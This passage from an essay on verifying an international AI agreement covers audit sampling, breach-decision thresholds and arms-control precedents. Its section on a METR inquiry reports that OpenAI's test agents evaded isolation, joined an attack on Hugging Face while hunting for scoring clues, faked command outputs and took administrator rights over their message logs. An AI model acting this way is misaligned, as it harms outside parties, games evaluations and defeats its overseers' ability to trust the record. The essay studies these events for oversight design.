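- No filter on the agreed equipment limits what A learns from its own satellites and spies.

Scher and colleagues' draft also lets the technical body rerun declared work. If the rerun takes place in a facility that both parties control, A learns only whether the results match.

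The parties can check a record without repeating all the work it describes. Suppose B's record of a month's work consists of 1,000 equal pieces and B has falsified 50 of them. If the technicians pick 60 pieces at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece. B must hand over fingerprints of the whole record before anyone chooses the pieces, because otherwise B could correct the pieces the technicians ask for.

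However, the rerun covers only what B declared. If B left its secret training out of the record, every rerun piece would still match, and the technicians would also need compute accounting to reveal the missing chip-hours. An undeclared site has no record to check. Reruns can therefore settle the dispute about B's known site but not a suspicion that B has another.

Daley also recommends that the parties test candidate methods together before they negotiate, to find out what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for the test ban, and its work later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. That work took two decades, though, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing.

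### The METR inquiry

OpenAI took the third route after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. It invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended and four weeks after OpenAI and METR had agreed on the terms.

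Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how a program would score their test.

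METR's findings depended heavily on its terms of access. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any contact with the agents' message board. To test this set, METR took 100 messages at random and checked whether it had the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise its report considerably. The report would have been less reliable if the investigators had left after the planned two days.

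METR could not check several things:

- It could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said that its own researchers had no access either.
- It had only OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unedited, though it noticed no sign of editing.
- The agents themselves could have altered evidence. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contain commands whose displayed results an agent had faked, in small tests that were easy to spot. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much, but could not rule it out.
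- It had too much text to read, so it relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR could not exclude the possibility that they had misled it.

The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier incidents in training and the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR wants more for a thorough investigation, including the ability to run every model involved and search the training data.

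METR was independent of OpenAI, but not completely. It took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions except where the text says so. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not check. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

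Hugging Face provided one check that did not depend on OpenAI. It said that it had cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts match that date. If B's agents broke into A's electricity grid, an investigator could likewise compare A's records of the attack with B's records of its agents, and neither party could easily forge a match.

OpenAI had already disclosed its agents' part in the attack when METR arrived, and it cooperated with METR. If B denied everything, it would have a reason to narrow the questions, choose which files to hand over and delete the rest. A and B would therefore need to agree on the investigator's terms before any dispute. The terms should say who chooses the records and who may redact them, and require B to preserve any model involved in a form the investigator can run. If B wants to redact a passage, a neutral official could read it and decide whether to allow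 the redaction.

They would also need to find investigators. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many people who understand large training runs well enough to investigate them work for the companies under suspicion or their rivals. A small permanent staff on industry salaries would cost little compared with the chips it monitored, but its members would need to wait before joining a company they had investigated.

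## Deciding that a breach has occurred

Inspectors and outside investigators can reduce the doubt about B's site, but they will rarely remove it. Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The strength required depends on the action, because a needless question does far less harm than a needless attack.

### How sure A has to be

Let *p* be the probability that B has broken the agreement. If A acts against an innocent B, it pays the cost of a wrong action, *W*. If A does nothing about a guilty B, it pays the cost of a missed breach, *M*. Assume for now that the right choice costs nothing in either case. A then expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *W* by acting and *p* × *M* by doing nothing, so it should act when

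*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Suppose A would lose 40 points by missing a breach. It would lose half a point by asking an innocent B for clarification, mostly through officials' time and B's irritation, so A should ask once the probability of a breach exceeds 0.5/40.5, or 1.2 per cent. Partly suspending the agreement would lose A 10 points if B is innocent, so the threshold is 20 per cent. Sabotaging a site would lose A 100 points if B is innocent, because it could start a conflict between two parties that had kept their word, so the threshold is 71 per cent.

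In the invented case, A screened 1,000 sites for one hidden cluster, and each test a site failed raised the probability that it held the cluster.

| Tests the site has failed | Probability of a hidden cluster | Ask for clarification (above 1.2%) | Suspend in part (above 20%) | Sabotage (above 71%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9% | Yes | No | No |
| First and second | 46% | Yes | Yes | No |
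| All three | 97% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A should suspend even though the probability that B has cheated is only 46 per cent, because a missed breach would be four times as bad as a needless suspension. It should present the suspension as a precaution, since an announcement that B had cheated would more likely be false than true.

At 97 per cent the rule permits even sabotage, though about one in 40 of the sites A sabotaged on such evidence would be innocent. The 97 per cent figure also assumes that the three tests err independently. If one innocent cause can make a site fail the last two, the figure may be as low as 44 per cent, far below the threshold for sabotage, so a government should rule out such a cause before it uses force.

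These probabilities depend on how much A trusted B to begin with. In terms of the evidence alone, A should act when

likelihood ratio > (*W*/*M*) × odds against a breach before the evidence.

If one site in 1,000 hides a cluster, the odds against a breach at any given site are 999 to 1. The evidence must then be about 12 times as probable under a breach as under compliance to justify a question, 250 times to justify a suspension and 2,500 times to justify sabotage. But an analyst who starts at even odds needs a ratio of only 0.25 for a suspension, so she would suspend the agreement with no evidence at all. An agreement that sets only a probability threshold for each response therefore lets the most distrustful party act almost whenever it likes. A and B could instead write a minimum likelihood ratio for each response into the text, since both can test the instruments.

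### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has measured the costs, and the bars move a long way with them.

| Cost of a missed breach | Bar for a question | Bar for a partial suspension | Bar for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2% | 20% | 71% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 4,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Someone who thinks that a secret training run could end in human extinction will use the bottom row, and would sabotage a site on little more than a positive result from the first screen. Someone who expects a slightly better chatbot will use the top row or something stricter. Two honest governments can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to act. They can also disagree about whose losses count. If A loses 10 points from a needless suspension and B loses another 30, and A counts both, the threshold for suspending rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and A should not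 suspend at 46 per cent.

The formula also assumes that acting averts the whole loss. If a clarification request stops a guilty B only half the time, the bar for asking rises to 2.4 per cent, and a site that has failed only the first test no longer justifies a request. B may also retaliate even if it did cheat. If this harms A by an amount *R*, the bar becomes *W*/(*W* + *M* − *R*). With *R* at 30 points, A needs to be 91 per cent sure before it sabotages the site. With *R* at 40 or more, sabotage is never better than doing nothing, even if A is certain that B cheated.

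To deter cheating, A may have to respond to weaker evidence than a single case would justify. If B knows that A never acts when it is less than 71 per cent confident, B can try to cheat in a way that leaves A only 60 per cent confident. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel model respond to weak evidence in this way, punishing each other even though they know that nobody has cheated. But if A punishes on very weak evidence, B gains little by complying. The formula cannot balance these effects because it covers only one case at a time.

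A can often also wait for better evidence. At a 46 per cent chance of a breach, suspending at once has an expected loss of 5.4 points. If A first runs the third test and suspends only if the site fails it, the expected loss drops to about 2 points. The test is worth running as long as the delay and the work add less than about 3.4 points. If B could finish its run in a few days, the delay alone may add more than that.

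### Standards of proof in law and diplomacy

Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the general rules for treaties between states, a party to a two-sided treaty may suspend or end it after a material breach by the other. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". B's undeclared run would probably qualify, since the purpose of the agreement is to have runs declared. If B filed a form two days late, it would violate the same provision, but lawyers disagree about whether such a trivial violation counts as material.

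If a treaty has more than two parties, the others can end it only if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the party that broke it. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last rule would fit a treaty against a race to build dangerous AI.

The article contains no standard of proof, but the convention slows the accuser down. Under Article 65, A must notify B of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If B objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a three-month delay cut the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to about seven, so A would probably plead urgency every time. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a shorter procedure, which the convention allows.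 Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and carries on as if the treaty were in force may lose its right to invoke the breach. A should therefore reserve its rights in writing when it asks its first private question.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has to say how sure it is of its findings. Lawyers commonly distinguish between a preponderance of evidence, where one side's evidence outweighs the other's, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which comes close to certainty. The court's own phrases, such as "proof in a convincing manner", may be only variations on these standards, according to *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022). The court has consistently required stronger evidence for what it calls charges of exceptional gravity, as *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) describes.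 In genocide cases it requires "fully conclusive" evidence, and it infers an intent to destroy a group from a state's conduct only if no other inference would be reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that this approach makes findings of genocide rare by design.

On 19 November 2026 the court made its first such finding against a state, ruling by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017 (Mail & Guardian, *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling*, 2026). *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), by the law firm Akin, explains how the judges reached this finding without formally lowering the standard. They allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" where Myanmar had controlled the information, kept investigators out or failed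 to investigate. The six dissenters on this point thought the majority had diluted the threshold and had not excluded other reasonable explanations.

The judges' approach would help A. B holds the logs, and if it refuses access or deletes them, a judge may draw conclusions from their absence. The accuser still has the burden of proof. Writing about the same case, Just Security, an online law journal, described offering an explanation as a tactical choice for the accused state, which has no legal duty to prove its innocence but runs a higher risk of losing if it doesn't explain.

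The genocide case also sets lower standards of evidence for smaller steps. According to Akin, a state must begin to investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act, and must try to prevent genocide once it should know of a serious risk. Only a finding of responsibility requires fully conclusive evidence. The formula produces roughly the same pattern. A court that rules nine years after the killings can no longer prevent them, so failing to hold a guilty state responsible does less harm than condemning an innocent one.

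Someone other than the government may also commit a breach. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it could not attribute their acts to Serbia, which it held responsible only for failing to prevent and punish them. A judge could similarly find that a company in B's territory trained a forbidden model without finding that B's government was behind it. An agreement could cover such cases by making each government responsible for preventing forbidden training runs in its territory.

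Investigators of chemical attacks use a less demanding standard. In 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention told its inspectorate to identify who had used such weapons in Syria. The inspectorate's investigation team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the party was responsible, the usual standard of international commissions of inquiry. In January 2023 it concluded on this standard that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 identified people. It had first tested other scenarios, including the Syrian and Russian claim that the attack was staged. The team is not a court, so governments still had to decide what should follow.

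American governments often grade their accusations. President Reagan's report to Congress in January 1984 called Soviet concealment of missile data a violation, the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" a violation, a new missile a "probable" violation and some large underground tests a "likely" violation. Grading lets a government show how sure it is and raise a weak suspicion without claiming proof. But to an ordinary reader "probable" and "likely" mean the same thing, and politicians can move a case up or down the scale. Between 2020 and 2026 the American position on China's test site hardened from "concerns" to an outright accusation, and outsiders could not tell whether the evidence or the policy had changed. If the grades corresponded to published likelihood ratios, B would at least have a specific claim to dispute.

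### Who decides

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each party alone | Quick, and can use secret evidence | Judges its own case, so others need not accept the result |
| A council of members | Can approve a joint response | Members may vote with their allies |
| Technical staff | Know the subject and can explain their method | Depend on the access that states give them |
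| A court | Gives reasons and binds both sides | Slow, and needs both sides' consent |

Existing treaties mix these arrangements. Under the test-ban treaty the staff only supply data, but Chalmers and Wingo point out that inspectors have a larger role elsewhere. The IAEA's inspectors must report non-compliance to their director general, who passes the report to a board of member states. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the decision to its Executive Council, but the staff must report any doubts about compliance to it. This division suits an AI agreement. Engineers can say how probable the meter readings would be if B had been training a model, while governments, which will bear the consequences, decide what probability of a breach justifies a suspension.

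When a council votes, the outcome may depend more on which side has to collect the votes than on the evidence. An inspection under the test-ban treaty needs 30 votes in a council of 51, whereas one under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Suppose each side has ten loyal allies in a council of 51 and the other 31 members judge the evidence. The accuser must convince 20 of the 31 to get an inspection under the test-ban rule, while the accused must convince 29 of them to stop one under the chemical rule. The chemical rule suits inspections, because an inspection does little harm if the suspicion is false. But a finding of breach can end the agreement, so the accuser should have to collect the votes for it.

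The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 and waited seven years for the judgment. But about ten weeks after the filing, the court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence, and it later found that Myanmar had broken that order, which was a separate breach. A court that can issue such orders quickly could be useful to A even if its final ruling came long after B had finished the model. The United States and China do not accept the court's jurisdiction in general, so a treaty between them would have to explicitly give the court jurisdiction.

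### Sanctions that return without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six major powers and the European Union was designed so that no great power could veto the punishment for a breach. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) describes the steps for a complaint.

| Step | Time allowed |
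|---|---|
| A joint commission of the parties discusses the complaint | 15 days |
| The foreign ministers discuss it | 15 days |
| An advisory board gives an opinion that binds nobody | 15 days |
| The joint commission considers the opinion | 5 days |
| The complaining party notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions return unless the council votes to keep them lifted | 30 days |

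The procedure lasts 80 days if every step takes its full time. In the last step, known as snapback, any permanent member of the council can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted. The complaining party only has to state that it believes Iran broke the deal. Nobody has to establish that a breach occurred, and the agreement sets no standard of proof for the complaining party's belief.

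The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits about a year later. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in 2020, but the joint commission never met on the complaint. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 August the three European governments notified the council. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. A Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the deadline failed by the same margin a week later, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline* (2025). The sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).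 They included an arms embargo and a ban on enriching uranium.

Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions never returned and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, taking the whole matter off the council's agenda. They make three main objections:

- The Europeans had not completed the earlier steps. Sedehi notes that the Europeans had used the same argument against Iran when it reduced its own compliance.
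- The Europeans acted in bad faith, because Iran had signed a new agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September and they went ahead regardless.
- The Europeans had broken the deal themselves by going along with American sanctions. The International Court of Justice has treated such arguments with caution.

Kurdistan24's *Iran to UN* reported that Iran, in a letter to the UN, also compared the move to an American snapback attempt in 2020, which the council rejected because the United States had left the deal. The comparison is weak because the Europeans never left.

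The objection about the earlier steps is the most serious. The resolution requires only a notification, but the deal is annexed to it, and under the deal a complaint reaches the council only after the other steps have failed. But if a complaint had to wait for a commission that did not meet, it might never have reached the council. The text does not deal with that possibility, and no court has ruled on it.

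Nobody can block the return of UN sanctions on Iran through snapback, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* notes, but Russia and China can obstruct their enforcement. The committee that supervises the sanctions works by consensus, so the two countries can stop it from listing new companies or adopting an agenda. They can also keep its panel of experts from re-forming. Any state may apply the sanctions, Sedehi concludes, but violations will go unaddressed. In June 2026 the Security Council could hold a meeting on the subject only after a vote of 11 to 2, according to United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. UN staff regard the sanctions as in force, but Russia rejects their view as unlawful.

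The response also made the facts harder to establish. After the June strikes, nobody outside Iran could be sure where its nuclear material was or what condition it was in, as Arms Control Today's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* noted. Iran then moved to suspend its deal with the inspectors.

An automatic penalty is a good way to stop a veto from blocking enforcement, but it shifts the dispute from whether B cheated to whether A followed the procedure. A and B could reduce the risk of a dispute over procedure by naming an official to certify, within a day or two, that A has completed each step. The agreement should also treat a step as complete if B does not turn up.

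### Proving that nothing is there

In November 2002, the Security Council declared in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was in material breach of its duty, dating from the 1991 Gulf War, to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. It offered Iraq "a final opportunity" and demanded a full declaration within 30 days. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December, much of it old material, and denied having any such weapons.

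Iraq had given good reason for suspicion by hiding a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995 and by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991 without keeping records that anyone could check. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the UN Security Council that about 6,500 chemical bombs remained unaccounted for. In February he warned against jumping to the conclusion that the missing items existed, although he could not exclude it. American and British leaders concluded that they did. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, a claim that came mainly from an Iraqi defector who later admitted to lying.

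By March inspectors had visited about 400 sites and found no stockpile. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix said that the remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and Spain withdrew a draft resolution that lacked the votes to pass, and the invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Searchers found only old, scattered munitions.

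Demanding proof of absence had made the wrong finding almost impossible to correct. Iraq had destroyed the bombs in secret and could not produce records of doing so. Missing records were as likely if it had destroyed the bombs as if it had kept them, so the gap had a likelihood ratio of about one, yet officials cited it as strong evidence that Iraq had kept them. They also treated fruitless inspections as a sign of skilful hiding. An American presidential commission found in 2005 that intelligence analysts had in effect shifted the burden of proof, looking for evidence that Iraq had no weapons.

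The inspectors' failure to find stockpiles in Iraq should have counted as evidence that there were none. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had stockpiles and thought that inspectors would find them 80 per cent of the time if they existed. She should have been 64 per cent sure after the inspectors found nothing, and only 26 per cent sure after a second, equally thorough and independent round also found nothing. With the costs used for A and B, her confidence would have started above the threshold for sabotage and dropped below it after the first round. The threshold for war should be far higher than the one for sabotage.

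The demand had some basis, because Iraq had accepted a duty to account for its weapons and had broken it. The mistake was to treat that breach as proof that the weapons existed. In an AI agreement, B might lose a data centre's logs through carelessness. The agreement should make that a breach with its own modest penalty, such as closer monitoring, and let A draw a cautious inference about whether B is hiding something. B can show what its known chips did but can never prove that it has no others, so the agreement should not require that proof.

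### Force on "credible evidence"

Scher and colleagues would let governments decide alone that a breach has occurred in the most dangerous case. Under Article XII of their draft treaty, a party may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party must first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

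The drafters argue that governments that understood the danger would act anyway, so an explicit rule deters cheating better and lets the treaty set limits. Given how they rate the danger, the formula also produces a low standard of proof. If missing a real project would do 4,000 points of harm and a wrong strike 100, a party should strike once it thinks the project is at least 2.4 per cent likely to be real. But a strike on a nuclear power could itself start a catastrophic war. If a wrong strike would do as much harm as a missed project, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and higher if even a justified strike would provoke retaliation. The draft does not define "credible", so each government would use its own estimates of harm.

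Article X uses almost the same wording for a far milder step, allowing a challenge inspection on "credible information". But B can veto the inspection if it sits on the council, while its accuser can bomb the site without anyone's consent. A government in a hurry would be tempted to skip the inspection, which is the step most likely to reveal a false alarm.

The evidence must also show that the activity is "aimed at" superintelligence. Meters can show that a run exceeded a limit, but its purpose must be inferred, as intent is in a genocide case. Some existing models exceed the draft's training limit, so a forbidden run may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

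The later review offers limited protection. The attacker may sit on the council, and if the council decides by consensus, as it must for inspections, the attacker can block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the article's requirements. A wrongly attacked B would say that the attack did not meet them, and the dispute would continue after the data centre had been destroyed. The precedents the drafters cite include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the strikes on Iran in June 2025, but not the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

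A stricter version could keep the deterrent while allowing force only after the accused had refused an inspection or when an inspection would clearly come too late. It could also require evidence from at least two sources that no single innocent explanation could account for. The attacking government could file a sealed copy of its evidence with the treaty's technical body before it acts. Reviewers could then judge what the government knew at the time, and the government could not replace a bad reason with a better one found after the attack.

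## Acting on a finding and repairing a wrong accusation

Once A or a council has decided how probable a breach is, A has to choose a response. A may later learn that B was innocent, and the responses differ in how much of the damage A could then undo. In the table, A still loses 40 points if it misses a breach, so it should act when the probability of a breach exceeds *W*/(*W* + 40), where *W* is the number of points A loses by acting against an innocent B. The point values are invented.

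| Response | Cost if B is innocent | Act above | How A can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 2 | 5% | Remove the meters, though A keeps what it learned |
| Suspending the matching obligation | 10 | 20% | Resume it and supply what A withheld |
| Suspending the whole agreement | 25 | 38% | Resume it, though models trained in the meantime remain |
| Withdrawal | 60 | 60% | Negotiate a new agreement |
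| Force | 100 | 71% | Pay for the damage, if B will accept that |

Suspending the matching obligation means that A stops doing for B what B has apparently stopped doing for A. For example, if B appears to have stopped declaring its training runs, A stops declaring its own. If B turns out to be innocent, A files the missing declarations and little is lost.

Withdrawal usually requires notice. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six months' notice, during which the departing party remained bound. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the leader has 8.6 months to respond to cheating after the first year, so six months' notice would use up most of that time. But a shorter notice period leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false.

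### Why doubtful findings call for reversible steps

Suppose A thinks there is a 46 per cent chance that B has cheated and expects another month of inquiry to settle the matter. If A withdraws now, its expected loss is 0.54 × 60, or 32 points. It could instead suspend its own declarations for the month. Say that this costs 1 point if B is innocent, and that the delay costs 5 points if B is guilty. The expected loss is then

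0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 5 = 2.8.

With these figures, A should withdraw at once only if it is more than 92 per cent sure of a violation. If B could finish its model within the month, however, A would lose the full 40 points by waiting, and the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. Reversible steps are worth taking only if the evidence can arrive before the violation is complete.

A mild first response may also tempt B to test how far it can go. In the inspection game, the weaker the penalty was, the more secret runs A had to catch to deter B. If B expects nothing worse than another meter, it may well risk a secret run.

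A reversible response can still be severe. Stopping chip deliveries for nine months would hurt B badly, but A could resume them within a day. The agreement could also set a deadline at each step for B to supply specified evidence. If B missed it, the next step would follow, so B would know in advance the consequences of staying silent.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles for ships and aircraft remained legal, and a party could test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests.

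Russia used this exception, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's November 2018 press briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. It first flew a new cruise missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

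The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) covers the dispute from the first tests in 2008. The US government made its case public piece by piece.

| Date | What Washington disclosed |
|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Its concern about the tests, in briefings to Congress |
| May 2013 | Its concern, to Russia |
| January 2014 | Its concern, to its NATO allies |
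| July 2014 | A public finding that Russia had violated the treaty, with no missile named and no evidence |
| By 2017 | The launcher's Russian designation, the manufacturers and the coordinates of the tests, to Russia |
| November 2017 | The name of the missile, to the public |
| November 2018 | How Russia had combined the two kinds of test, to the public |

Some senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect the ratification of New START. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior American arms-control official, said that analysts initially had no reason to think the missile was for use on land and learned otherwise only later in the test series. Both accounts may be true, and the test method would have slowed any analyst.

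Russia denied the accusation, asked for more evidence and accused the United States in turn. Its complaint about the public evidence was fair, because outside experts spent years guessing which missile the United States meant, and several picked one that American officials later ruled out. Russia changed its account after CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* and other reports had spread the missile's name. In November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the missile existed but was an upgrade of a legal one, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. An innocent government might also hide a new weapon, so the earlier silence proves little. But Russia never explained the long flights from the fixed launcher, the one point on which the two countries' accounts could not both be true.

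Russia made three counter-accusations:

- The United States used medium-range rockets as targets in missile-defence tests. The treaty allowed this, since the rockets had never carried weapons.
- American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington answered that a drone flies home and a missile does not.
- The Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same type does on ships. Washington said that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment.

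The complaint about the launchers was the strongest. The Congressional Research Service found that it did not fit the treaty's definitions, but thought Washington might still gain by doing more to reassure Russia. The treaty did not require a visible difference between the two versions, and it was unclear whether there would be one.

The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but it had not met since 2000. Either side could summon it, yet Washington did so only in October 2016, more than three years after first raising the matter with Moscow. The meeting that November achieved nothing. Russia apparently began to deploy the missile the following month, so a second meeting in December 2017 dealt with missiles that were already deployed. An earlier meeting might also have failed, but in 2013 Russia could have ended the dispute by dropping a test programme.

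The American response up to that point bears on the worry about mild steps. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that exposure was holding Russia back from deploying the missile, but a year later it no longer was. In December 2017 the Trump administration imposed economic measures on the missile's makers and began research, which the treaty allowed, on an American equivalent. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. An earlier Pentagon plan had included investments that the United States would make whether or not Russia complied.

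On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. At talks in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, arguing that an inspection could not establish the missile's range, and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but the NATO countries did not attend. Both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August.

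Later evidence supports the American finding. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a Ukrainian official who said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and a military source who said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters also reviewed pictures of fragments marked 9M729 from a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. The missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis found them consistent with how he expected the weapon to look. Ukraine has an interest in making the claim, and Russia may have changed the missile since 2019. Still, it is hard to believe that the design could only ever reach 480 kilometres.

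### Ambiguous evidence or waning interest

The ambiguity gave Russia time. Six years passed between the first tests and the public finding. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general called a violation only the "most plausible assessment", and the allies did not fully endorse the American finding until December. If the allies had all been convinced in 2014, Russia would have faced joint pressure before it deployed anything.

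But by 2018 the American government had no real doubt about the missile, so uncertainty does not explain why it left the treaty. Both countries had other reasons to want to leave. In 2007 Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart that Moscow wanted to withdraw so that it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. A joint attempt to bring other countries into the treaty failed. Trump cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had co-written a 2014 article that said the treaty had been obsolete even before Russia cheated. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that Bolton's presence explained the withdrawal better than the violation did.

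The timing also suggests that American interest in the treaty was waning. In December 2017 the administration called it a pillar of international security. Ten months later the administration announced its withdrawal, although little new information about the missile had become public in between. Russia could also have left openly, but American intelligence believed that Russia stayed to keep the United States bound while it built the missile.

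So the dispute lasted as long as it did largely because of the ambiguity, and neither side made the concessions that might have ended it because both were losing interest in the treaty. If either had badly wanted the treaty, the offer in Geneva could have led to test flights with both sides' instruments. A and B could reduce the temptation to cheat secretly by reviewing their thresholds every year or two. A party that had come to dislike the terms could then say so without first breaking them.

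### New START and a breach in the open

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused an American request to resume them, saying that visa and travel problems kept its own inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that their sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in non-compliance for the first time since the treaty took effect in 2011.

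In February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, giving Western support for Ukraine as his main reason. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

The United States came close to suspending the matching obligation in response. In June 2023 Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that it would no longer send Russia telemetry, the flight data from missile launches. The United States kept to the treaty's limits and remained ready to resume inspections. This made it possible to restore full implementation, but it put little pressure on Moscow, which had already decided to do without inspections. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department still could not certify Russian compliance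 and called Russia's suspension legally invalid. The treaty expired in February 2026.

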